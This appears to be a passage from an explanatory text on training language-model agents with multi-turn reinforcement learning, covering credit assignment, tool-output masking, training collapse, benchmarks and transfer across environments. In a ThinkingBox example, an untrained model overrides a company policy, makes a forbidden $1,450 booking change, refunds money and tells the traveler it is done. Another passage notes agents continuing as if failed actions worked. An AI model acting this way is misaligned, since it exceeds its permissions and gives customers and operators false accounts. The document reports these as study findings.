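The prompt doesn't contain the function, so the model has to find it. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes such tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has seven parts. Five of them (states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount) also describe the can-collecting robot. The other two are a set of possible observations, Ω, and a rule, O, that determines what the agent observes in each state. In the repair task, the state includes every file in the project, while an observation is the text that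 one command returns.

Because the agent never sees the full state, it chooses each action from the history so far,

hₜ = (u, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ),

where u is the task prompt, each o is an observation and each a is an action. The policy is π(aₜ | hₜ), and training tries to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards,

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ].

Zhang and colleagues' survey of agentic reinforcement learning treats single-answer training as the special case in which the episode ends after one action. The sum of rewards then has one term, the prompt is the entire state, and the model's answer doesn't change its environment.

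Gathering information becomes worthwhile when a model has more turns. Opening a file earns no reward, just as recharging earned the robot nothing, but it can make a later edit succeed. Mistakes also last longer. A bad edit stays in the file until the model replaces it, and an agent that refunds the wrong customer may be unable to undo the payment.

### One repair, one reward

The repair might go like this:

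1. The model opens the file and reads the function.
2. It adds 1 to the result, so 10 products now give 4 pages, as they should.
3. It runs the tests, and one fails. With 9 products at 3 per page, the function should return 3 but returns 4.
4. It rewrites the function to round up.
5. It runs the tests again. They all pass, and the attempt earns a reward of 1.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the wrong edit in step 2 gets as much credit as the right one in step 4. The wrong product in the 7 × 8 example got credit for the same reason.

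Other attempts can correct this. Suppose that in a group of eight, four attempts start with the wrong edit and only one of them recovers and passes. The other four start with the right edit, and three of them pass. Half the attempts succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The wrong first edit gets +1 once and −1 three times, for a total of −2, and the right one gets +2, so on balance training discourages the mistake.

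Rewarding the final result can also teach a model to respond to feedback and recover from mistakes. Among the attempts with the wrong edit, the one in which the model read the failed test and tried again got +1, and those in which it gave up got −1. But the signal is noisy. A long attempt may contain dozens of actions that all share one score, so it takes many attempts to separate the useful actions from the rest.

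### Keeping tool output out of the loss

The text of an attempt includes both what the model wrote and what its tools returned. For example, a failed test's error message appears in the same sequence as the model's edits. Developers mask the tool output because the model didn't write it. The model can still read masked text, but the weight update excludes it.

The policy gradient explains why. The log probability of a whole attempt τ is

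log p(τ) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) + Σₜ log P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

The first sum covers the model's actions and the second covers the environment's responses. Changing the model's weights doesn't change how the test program responds to a given edit, so the gradient of the second sum is zero.

A training program has to exclude the tokens the model didn't write, because a language model assigns a probability to every token in its context, whoever wrote it. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to use a search engine, multiplies each token's contribution to the training objective by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if the search engine returned it. It then divides the total by the number of tokens the model wrote, so a long search result doesn't reduce the weight of those tokens.

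Without the mask, a successful attempt would make the model more likely to write the search results itself, in effect training it to invent them. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masks retrieved documents because the model isn't meant to generate them. *R-Search* (2025) adds that including them in the loss can make the gradient noisier and pull training away from its objective. *R-Search* doesn't mask the evidence the model writes down after reading a document, since choosing what to note is one of the model's own actions.

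### Credit for individual turns

Masking removes text that deserves no credit, but the wrong edit still gets too much. One remedy is a value model, the second network that PPO uses to predict the final reward. If its prediction falls after an action, the action probably did harm. The credit for an action is

δ = r + γV(after) − V(before),

where r is any reward the action earned at once and V is the predicted reward from that point on. The table applies this to the repair with made-up predictions and γ = 1. The last column shows what GRPO would give each action in the group of eight.

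| Action | V before | V after | Credit from value model | Credit from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +1 |
| Make the wrong edit | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Run the tests | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +1 |
| Make the right edit | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1 |
| Run the tests and finish | 0.9 | (reward of 1) | +0.1 | +1 |

In practice, PPO also passes part of each later change back to earlier actions. The method is only as good as the predictions.

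Another remedy is to reward progress along the way, for instance any increase in the share of tests that pass. Before the repair, the test with 9 products passes and the test with 10 fails. The wrong edit reverses these results, so one of the two tests still passes and the edit gets no reward. The right edit makes both pass and is rewarded for the improvement. This works only if partial progress can be measured, and a badly chosen measure can mislead, as it did the chess program that learned to capture pieces and lose.

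### From search engines to long tasks

Language models used tools before anyone trained them to do so with reinforcement learning. As Jin and colleagues point out, ReAct used prompting and Toolformer used supervised fine-tuning. Their *Search-R1*, from March 2025, extended R1-Zero's approach by training models to search.

The prompt tells the model to reason first and to search if it lacks some knowledge, with any number of searches allowed. When the model finishes a query, the program pauses it, fetches passages, inserts them into the text and lets it continue. The attempt ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the correct one, so the model has to learn from that alone when searching is useful.

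On seven sets of questions, this improved performance by an average of 41% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter one, compared with other ways of supplying retrieved documents. These gains are relative, so a 41% improvement would raise a score of 30% to about 42%.

If the model writes neither a valid query nor an answer, the program adds this text to the attempt: "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." A reader of the finished trace could easily mistake it for the model's own self-reflection.

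Other teams put code execution inside the reasoning trace. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReTool, which alternates between written reasoning and running code, and learns from outcomes when and how to call the code.

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that could also search the web and run code. Zhang and colleagues credit models like it with turning researchers' attention to agentic training. OpenAI did not publish o3's training environments or its scores from before it learned to use tools, so outsiders can't tell how much agentic training contributed to its performance.

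Chinese developers of open-weight models moved in the same direction with Moonshot AI's Kimi series and the GLM series. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the developers trained GLM-4.5's agents by rewarding outcomes and repeatedly having the model learn from its own output. For GLM-5, they built asynchronous reinforcement learning, which lets the model learn continuously from long interactions.

One attempt at a software task may take two minutes and another an hour. If every update waits for the slowest attempt, most of the processors sit idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by updating the model while some attempts are still running, but some updates then use attempts from an older version of the model.

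The GLM-5 team says these algorithms improved the model's planning and self-correction and contributed directly to its strength in real-world coding. That may be right, but GLM-5 differs from GLM-4.5 in more than its reinforcement learning, so a better coding score doesn't show how much the new algorithms helped.

### Why training collapses

Reinforcement learning over many turns often fails. *RAGEN* trained small Qwen2.5 models, mostly with 0.5 billion parameters, on four tasks: a gambling choice, the puzzle games Sokoban and Frozen Lake, and a simulated shopping site. In the gambling task and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed.

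Early in training, the models reasoned about the gambling task in varied ways, but later they repeated the same phrases. The researchers call this the "Echo Trap". In their explanation, training amplified wording that had happened to earn a reward, until the models stopped exploring.

Some warning signs appear before the collapse. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward was still near its best. The average collapsed around step 90. Once the gradient spiked, the models rarely recovered.

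This suggested training on the tasks where results vary most. In the same game, keeping the 75% of tasks with the most varied results postponed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping only the top 50% prevented it. *DAPO* similarly discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail.

Reasoning could fade even when training was stable. The researchers told the models to think before each action, but the models often went back to choosing actions directly when thinking brought no extra reward. Sometimes they wrote reasoning that didn't match the state of the game. This fits Hanna and Corrado's theory, in which training favors a thought only if it improves the next action. These were tiny models on simple games, so the result may not hold for large agents.

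*A Practitioner's Guide* compared algorithms on TextWorld, a text adventure where the player explores rooms and handles objects. The easier version has two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest, and the harder one doubles all three. RLOO, like GRPO, compares whole attempts with one another and has no value model. The table gives the percentage of quests completed.

| Model and version | Before training | GRPO | RLOO | PPO |
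|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, easier | 15 | 18 | 51 | 88 |
| 1.5 billion, harder | 1 | 2 | 0 | 59 |
| 7 billion, easier | 65 | 79 | 97 | 98 |
| 7 billion, harder | 28 | 36 | 47 | 72 |

PPO did best in every row, and its lead was largest where the model was weak or the quest was long, as we would expect if its value model helps to assign credit. (The researchers' conclusion ranks GRPO with PPO and above RLOO, but GRPO does worse than RLOO in three of the table's four rows.) But in *RAGEN*, GRPO was more stable than PPO in Frozen Lake, where random slips make the final reward hard to predict.

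More frequent rewards had uneven effects. On another set of TextWorld quests, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 29% before training. After PPO training, the model completed 41% with rewards about every ten steps, 29% with rewards about every three steps, and 58% with rewards at almost every step. After RLOO training, it completed 35% with the least frequent rewards and 55% with either of the more frequent schedules.

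On real software problems from SWE-Gym, an 8-billion-parameter model initially passed 4% of the tests. Training it with a reward for passing every test left it at 4.2%. An all-or-nothing reward can't teach much if nearly every attempt fails. A reward for the share of tests passed raised the score to 22%, while rewards based on tests written by other language models raised it to 7.2% and 9.3%. The evaluation used only 25 problems and measured the share of tests passed, the same quantity the most successful reward was based on, so it doesn't show that the model completed 22% of the repairs.

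The number of actions an agent may take also limits what it can learn. With a limit of ten tool calls per SWE-Gym problem, training did not raise the score above 3%. With 40 calls and more room for text, training raised it from 4% to 22%. In the easier TextWorld quests, PPO reached 55% with a limit of six steps and 88% with sixteen. Part of the reason may be that an agent that runs out of steps after its first mistake never earns a reward for recovering.

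### Building an environment

Training an agent also requires an environment for it to act in and a reliable way to tell whether it succeeded. Microsoft's ThinkingBox provides both for office work such as changing bookings and processing insurance claims. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveler who wants a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the reservation and reports that it has added the request. A judge who read only the conversation would call this a success, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

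Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define each task by five things:

- the initial records, such as a booking with no special requests and an open support ticket;
- the user's goal;
- the tools through which the agent can read and change records;
- a simulated user, played by a language model, who reveals details such as the booking reference only when asked;
- a set of hidden checks on the final records.

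Each check cᵢ gives 1 or 0, and the reward is their product, c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, so a single failed check makes it 0. To earn the reward in the quiet-room task, the agent must record the request in the booking and the correct resolution on the ticket, without making unwanted changes elsewhere.

The checks don't depend on the order in which the agent used its tools. An agent may open the ticket before the booking or retry a failed lookup, and a test that required one fixed sequence would reject good solutions. In 30 of the benchmark's 507 tasks, a language model also judges one property of the final message, such as whether the message reveals confidential information.

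Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records. GRPO requires this because it compares the scores of a group of attempts at the same problem. If one attempt had already changed the booking, the next would face a different task, and their scores wouldn't be comparable. Technical faults can also distort rewards. The software described in Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, which runs the benchmark for evaluation, reports a crashed service separately so that it doesn't count as the agent's failure.

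### What fifty training steps changed

Li and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO. They first had the model attempt a larger collection of tasks, estimated its success rate on each, and kept 187 that it was likely to complete between 8% and 90% of the time. None of these tasks were in the benchmark. Each training step used 18 groups of eight attempts, and the program replaced any group whose attempts all got the same score. Fifty steps used about 7,200 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

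The team then gave the model 20 attempts at each of the 507 benchmark tasks.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks completed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks completed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The second row rose so steeply because succeeding 20 times in a row requires a very high success rate. A model that completes a task 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of completing it 20 times in a row, while at 99% the chance is 82%. The last row, from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, shows that the model didn't complete a wider range of tasks, though the drop of seven could be chance. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, where training made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

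Reliability matters a lot in an agent. In one benchmark task, a traveler asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy forbids without a manager's approval. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that before training, the model made the change anyway in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveler it was done. After training, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20. This doesn't mean all 20 attempts passed, because avoiding the forbidden change is only part of the task.

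The trained Qwen model also scored slightly higher than much larger general models, including Kimi K3 (57.4%), which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.3%). Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is within the margin of error, and only the Qwen model was trained on tasks of this kind. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than all of them, at 66.5%. The Qwen result comes from the best checkpoint of a single run. If the team picked that checkpoint by its benchmark score, the nine-point gain is somewhat too high.

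Even the strongest models still struggle to recover from setbacks. Li and colleagues classified the failed attempts of 14 models they hadn't trained themselves. In an average of 79.9% of each model's failures, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. The share was 96.4% for Claude Opus 5, but this doesn't mean that stronger models recover less often, because the percentages are of failed attempts, not all attempts.

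### How much comes from reinforcement learning?

The ThinkingBox experiment isolates the effect of one round of reinforcement learning, because the prompts, tools and simulated user stayed the same. That round raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate by 9.1 percentage points, from a baseline of 51.7%. The baseline doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone, because the developer had already post-trained the model and may have used reinforcement learning with tools.

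Imitation is the main rival explanation. *A Practitioner's Guide* compared it with reinforcement learning by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of the two. The study counted each demonstration as ten practice attempts and limited the total to 1,000 attempts. The first two rows below fall outside that limit. All the training used the easier TextWorld quests, and the table gives the percentage of quests completed.

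| Training | Easier quests | Harder quests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 1 |
| 5,000 attempts | 88 | 12 |
| 1,000 attempts | 54 | 11 |
| 60 demonstrations | 71 | 53 |
| 60 demonstrations, then 400 attempts | 85 | 59 |
| 80 demonstrations | 94 | 29 |
| 80 demonstrations, then 200 attempts | 95 | 35 |
| 100 demonstrations | 95 | 55 |

Reinforcement learning alone taught the model the quests it practiced, but demonstrations improved its performance on harder quests far more. The researchers nevertheless conclude that reinforcement learning is essential for generalization, because the model scored 59% on the harder quests when trained with reinforcement learning and 60 demonstrations, compared with 55% when trained with demonstrations alone.

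That is weak evidence for the conclusion. The score on the harder quests fell from 53% to 29% when the number of demonstrations rose from 60 to 80, then rose to 55% with 100, so chance variation between runs is probably much larger than four points. Across all four mixtures tested, adding reinforcement learning after the demonstrations raised scores by an average of about four points on the easier quests and one point on the harder ones.

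The comparison favors imitation in one respect, because TextWorld generates a perfect solution for every quest and nobody has perfect solutions for most real work. Demonstrations from a different task can even hurt later training. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the household game ALFWorld before training it on TextWorld, or the reverse, reinforcement learning quickly collapsed.

In Light and colleagues' experiment with programming agents, reinforcement learning with GRPO also did only slightly better than training the agent to imitate its own attempts.

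Imitation and reinforcement learning are also hard to separate in finished models, because developers often fine-tune one model on the successful attempts of another that learned from rewards, as DeepSeek did with Dev3.

The harness matters as well. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as "LLM + Harness", and the harness runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing that makes the model look autonomous. Reflexion showed that a model with a suitable harness can act on feedback and keep trying without any agentic training.

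However, a harness can't fully make up for a lack of training. On SWE-Gym, raising the limit from 10 tool calls to 40 improved the untrained model's score only from 3% to 4%, while the model trained under the larger limit scored 22%. The extra calls helped little until the model had learned to use them, which required training in a harness that allowed them.

All these comparisons start from models that could already follow instructions, most of them small. Results for the largest commercial agents can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because a released model's score also reflects its pretraining, demonstrations and harness. ThinkingBox's training code is public, but according to PyTorchKR, Microsoft did not release the 187 training tasks, only 39 examples that show the format. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the run or check how closely the training tasks resemble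 the benchmark.

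## Do the learned skills carry over to new tasks and environments?

Microsoft tested its ThinkingBox agent on the same kind of office tasks the agent had practiced, so its improvement doesn't show how it would do with different tools or outside an office.

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, distinguish an environment from a task. The environment fixes the states, actions and transitions, and a task adds a starting point, a reward and a condition for ending the attempt, so one online shop can host any number of tasks. A skill may therefore have to carry over:

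- to harder tasks in the same environment;
- to a new environment, with different observations and actions;
- from written reasoning to acting with tools;
- from separate tasks to continuous operation, where nobody resets the environment.

### Harder tasks in a familiar environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, SearchQA poses questions that require a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting Minecraft items, ALFWorld is the household game, and BabyAI is a grid world. The team divided the tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model completed them. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the hard tasks, out of 100.

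| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks produced between 64% and 94% of the improvement from training on hard ones. A likely reason is that much of what a model learns in an environment is which commands work and what the replies mean, and these are the same for easy and hard tasks. The agents also needed fewer turns after training. The smaller model's average fell from 10.8 turns to 4.2 after it trained on easy BabyAI tasks.

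"Hard" here means only that the untrained model often failed. Skills carry over less well to tasks that are difficult because they are long, as the TextWorld quests and the multiplication experiment showed.

### A new environment

Xi and colleagues then tested each trained model in the four environments it hadn't been trained in. The table shows the change in score in points.

| Trained in | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
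|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Outside the training environment, the smaller model gained an average of 3.3 points and the larger one gained 3.4, less than a tenth of their gains inside it.

The 7-billion-parameter model's largest single transfer came from training on SearchQA, which raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, plausibly because both environments require searching. In an example from the paper, the untrained model pastes the customer's whole request into the shop's search box and gets irrelevant products, while the trained model searches for the key details and finds the right product.

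The largest loss is harder to explain. After training in BabyAI, the same model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the model came to depend on this list and couldn't choose valid actions without it. But the 3-billion-parameter model also trained with the list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Dependence on the list can't fully explain the loss unless it affects only the larger model.

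The team attributes the uneven results more generally to differences in background knowledge, observations and available actions. Skills learned in other environments helped least in ALFWorld and SearchQA, which accept only exactly worded actions and give little guidance after a mistake. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens." after every invalid command. This explanation is reasonable, but the five environments differ in all these respects, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference matters most.

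Recovering from failure didn't reliably carry over either. In one SearchQA example, a model trained in that environment makes its queries more specific after a failed search and eventually finds the answer, while a model trained in ALFWorld keeps sending nearly identical queries and getting the same results. This is only one example, but it suggests that a model can learn to revise one kind of action without learning to revise in general.

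Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini classify the failures. In every setting, more than 10% of failures involved the agent becoming confident too early and no longer checking. They conclude that trained agents tend to be overconfident and to lack self-reflection. But they don't report the same breakdown for the untrained models, so the overconfidence may predate the training.

### One environment after another

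A model that learns a new skill can lose an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Xi and colleagues measured this by training the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then in a second, for all twenty ordered pairs of environments.

After training in a second environment, the model's score in the first fell by only 2.0 points on average. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training on SearchQA. When the model learned WebShop and then TextCraft, its WebShop score went from 86.5 to 86.3.

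The first environment didn't give the model an advantage in the second, however. Xi and colleagues write that sequential training "matches or exceeds" training in the second environment alone, but their own scores are lower in 15 of the 20 pairs, by an average of 2.3 points across all of them. In BabyAI, the model scored 88.8 when it trained only there and 75.6 when it had trained in ALFWorld first. (Earlier practice might still have made learning faster, which a final score doesn't show.)

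The training order also affected performance in environments the model had never practiced in. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, while the reverse order gave 25.0. The team suggests that moving from an environment with helpful feedback to a stricter one acts as a curriculum. Even with the better order, the model scored slightly lower on ALFWorld than it had before training (24.1 against 26.6).

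Training in the five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing their tasks together, although skills in ALFWorld and SearchQA faded more over the long sequence. So a 7-billion-parameter model can learn all five skills. But the mixed training included all five environments, so the result doesn't show whether it would prepare a model for a sixth.

### What makes an environment good practice

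Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) that training in one environment usually made an agent worse in others. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and repeated every experiment three times.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its success rate there had almost no room to fall. The team therefore prepared two stronger starting models. One was trained with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other with supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on a model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

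The table shows what happened to the fine-tuned starting model. Changes are in percentage points of success.

| Training environment | Average characters per state | Average steps per attempt | Change there | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

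Liu and colleagues connect smaller losses with how much text the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task takes. They estimate planning from the length of attempts, counting each failure as the maximum of 50 steps. Realism mattered less. A model trained on Sokoban's abstract box puzzles scored 13.0% in the laboratory, compared with 10.0% for one trained in ALFWorld's household, although the household tasks look much more like the laboratory tasks.

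The researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish such a pattern. ALFWorld also produced by far the largest gain in training, so its model may have lost more elsewhere simply because it changed more. To check this, the team trained the Sokoban model for twice as long, until its gain in Sokoban reached 68.4 points. It still scored 36.9% in WebShop, compared with 30.5% for the ALFWorld model. In SciWorld, though, its advantage disappeared (9.7% against 10.0%).

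The stronger test changed one property directly. During training, the researchers added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the attempts, such as a remark that the wall was blue. The goal, actions and reward stayed the same. Across the 15 comparisons in new environments, the added text raised the success rate in 11, lowered it in three and left one unchanged. The average success rate in those comparisons was 23.2% before reinforcement learning, 16.4% after ordinary training and 19.2% after training with the added text. The distractions therefore prevented about 40% of the loss. (Some of the paper's published percentages are larger than its success rates imply.)

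This is good evidence that longer, noisier observations make training less damaging, probably because the model has to find the relevant details instead of relying on a fixed layout. It doesn't test the effect of planning, which the researchers couldn't change without changing the task.

They also trained models to act without writing any reasoning first. This sometimes worked better in the training environment. The fine-tuned starting model gained 60.7 points in Sokoban without reasoning and 35.7 with it. But the model trained without reasoning scored 9.2% in ALFWorld, compared with 20.0% for the one that reasoned. The most extreme case was a model trained in ALFWorld, which scored 30.5% in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

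Hanna and Corrado's theory explains why a reward might not favor thinking that adds nothing in the training environment. These results suggest that such thinking can still be worth keeping because it helps in unfamiliar environments. The models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of training with reasoning from the benefit of reasoning during the tests.

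### Does imitation generalize worse?

Many researchers expect reinforcement learning to generalize better than supervised fine-tuning. The best-known statement of this view is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Huan and colleagues also compared the two methods in 2025, testing whether training on mathematics improves general abilities, with tasks that end after a single response. Liu and colleagues report that, in this study, reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's abilities in other domains.

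Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than imitation, one reason being that it trains a model on text the model already tends to produce, while imitation can pull it towards text it would rarely write. *TSRL* (2026) says that reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its previous policy but needs much more interaction because rewards are sparse and late. The small amount of forgetting in Xi and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation, although they had no imitation-trained models for comparison.

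The contrast in Chu and colleagues' title is too simple for agents. In the TextWorld experiments, demonstrations of easier quests prepared the model for harder ones far better than reinforcement learning alone did. In multiplication, however, imitation did much worse.

Fine-tuning a model by imitation can also change how well it keeps other skills during reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban, the WebShop score of the model without fine-tuning fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the fine-tuned model's score fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The fine-tuning data included WebShop attempts, which seems to have made that skill harder to lose. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on Sokoban, which was not in its data. After training in WebShop, the model without fine-tuning kept its Sokoban score (12.5% before, 12.8% after), but the fine-tuned model's score fell from 14.1%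 to 9.0%.

### From reasoning to acting

Practicing only written reasoning might make a model better at using tools, or the model might need practice with the tools. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of practice. Their environment, LLM-in-Sandbox, is an isolated virtual computer on which the model can run commands, edit files and declare that it has finished.

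In the training tasks, the model answered questions about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and other texts. In one version, the model read the text in its prompt and answered in writing. In the other, the text was in files on the computer, often among unrelated files, and the model had to find it. Both versions rewarded only the final answer.

The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's scores when it could use the computer. The last column comes from a separate run that trained the model only on mathematics problems, also with the computer.

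| Test | Before training | Text-only practice | Practice on the computer | Mathematics on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 33.1 | 53.3 | 51.0 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 26.0 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 50.4 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 14.1 | 17.6 | 11.3 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| Software repair | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 15.2 |

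Text-only practice raised the average of the first six scores by 2.4 points, and practice on the computer raised it by 10.0. Written reasoning therefore carried over only slightly to acting. But in software repair, the most typical agent task of the seven, the two kinds of practice worked equally well.

Much of the gain came from learning basic use of the computer. Before training, the model scored 46.0% in mathematics without the computer, and access to it lowered that score by 13.5 points. Most of the 20.8-point improvement from training only made up for this loss. The untrained model took an average of 23.7 turns per task and rarely did anything useful with them. After training, it took 7.0 turns, and it ran calculations and used files more than twice as often per turn.

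Qwen3-Coder-30B, a stronger model, had less to learn because it could already use the computer well. Practice on the computer raised its average across the six tests by 2.3 points. Almost all of that gain came from long documents, where its score rose from 23.9% to 36.1%.

After practicing mathematics on the computer, the small model improved by an average of 5.9 points on the five other non-coding tests when it could use the computer, but by only 0.4 when it couldn't. The skill that carried over to other subjects was therefore mostly computer use. Mathematics training also raised the model's software repair score by 4.0 points, but training on software repair hardly helped with anything else.

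Cheng and colleagues also argue that practice on the computer improves a model's reasoning without it. The small model's average on text-only tests rose from 29.6% to 31.2% after practice on the computer, compared with 29.3% after text-only practice. The model also used about 37 phrases per response that signal checking, up from 20. The researchers take this as a sign that it had internalized verification, but they counted the phrases by pattern matching and didn't test whether the checks caught errors. In the larger model, each kind of practice raised the text-only average by about one point.

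### Learning to revise over many rounds

*AREX-2* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, proposes that improving a solution round by round, a form of reflection, is a general skill that a model can learn in one field and use in another.

A teacher agent produced the training examples by spending hours on each of many machine learning and programming tasks. It submitted a solution, saw its score, changed something and tried again. The team kept the runs that ended with a high score, including their failed rounds. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to imitate the decisions that made progress, such as diagnosing a failure or changing strategy. The failures stayed in the context, so the model learned to respond to them without learning to repeat them.

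This training is evidence about whether a habit of revision can transfer, but it used no reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence about whether reward produces a transferable habit.

The team describes total improvement as approximately r̄ × T\*, where T\* is the number of rounds that still bring a worthwhile gain and r̄ is the average gain in those rounds. An agent that gains 2 points in each of ten rounds and then stalls improves by 20 points in total, however many more rounds it gets. On a set of open-ended programming problems, AREX-2 scored 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours, at 44.7. Each score is for the best solution so far, so it can't fall, but it would level off if the model stopped finding improvements.

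AREX-2 was tested for transfer on web research. Its training included the same research data as its predecessor's, and all the new examples came from machine learning and programming. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, it scored 84.0%, compared with 82.5% for the larger of two earlier AREX models. On three other tests, its lead ranged from 0.2 to 6.8 points. It was also much more efficient, leading by more than 12 points on BrowseComp when both models made about 140 calls per question. Nobody told the models during these runs whether their answers were right.

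The team concludes that revision skills transferred from programming to research. The comparison with the earlier system doesn't isolate this effect, because *AREX* (2026) describes that system as a Qwen3.5-family model, while AREX-2 started from the newer Qwen3.8. A better starting model could account for some or all of the difference. A fair test would be to train Qwen3.8-27B on the old research data alone and compare it with AREX-2.

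The team did run a similar control in machine learning, one of the fields the new examples came from. The untrained model won a medal in 68.2% of a set of competition tasks, and AREX-2 won one in 81.8%, with the same background documents and number of rounds. Training on the examples clearly helped, but this doesn't show transfer to a new field.

### When nobody resets the environment

The agents described so far all worked on separate tasks, though a single task could take hours. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) notes that agent benchmarks typically score each task alone, with a fresh agent. An assistant used at work would have to deal with the files it left the day before, including any it had damaged.

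*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests this with chains of tasks in Gmail. For example, the agent might create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, and a program checks the state of the mailbox. Qwen-32B completed 32.4% of three-step chains. If every step were equally difficult, it would succeed at about 69% of steps and complete about 2% of ten-step chains.

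Notes from earlier attempts, added to the prompt as in Reflexion, raised the three-step score to 46.5%.

Training with rewards is difficult when an agent's actions can't be undone. GRPO needs every attempt to start from the same state, but the first attempt may already have changed that state, for example by sending an email. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) studies agents that get only one attempt at each situation. Its system stores past attempts and reuses them for several weight updates. On an adversarial task, updating the weights helped more with later situations and caused less forgetting than keeping the experience in the prompt.

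Training on real phones raises a similar problem, because a complete reset takes several minutes and a social media post can't be undone from the phone. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) therefore lets most changes persist from one attempt to the next and does a full reset only periodically. Its developers argue that these leftover changes should make agents more robust. That would fit Liu and colleagues' results with irrelevant text, but unlike irrelevant text, leftover changes can make a task impossible or complete it before the agent starts.

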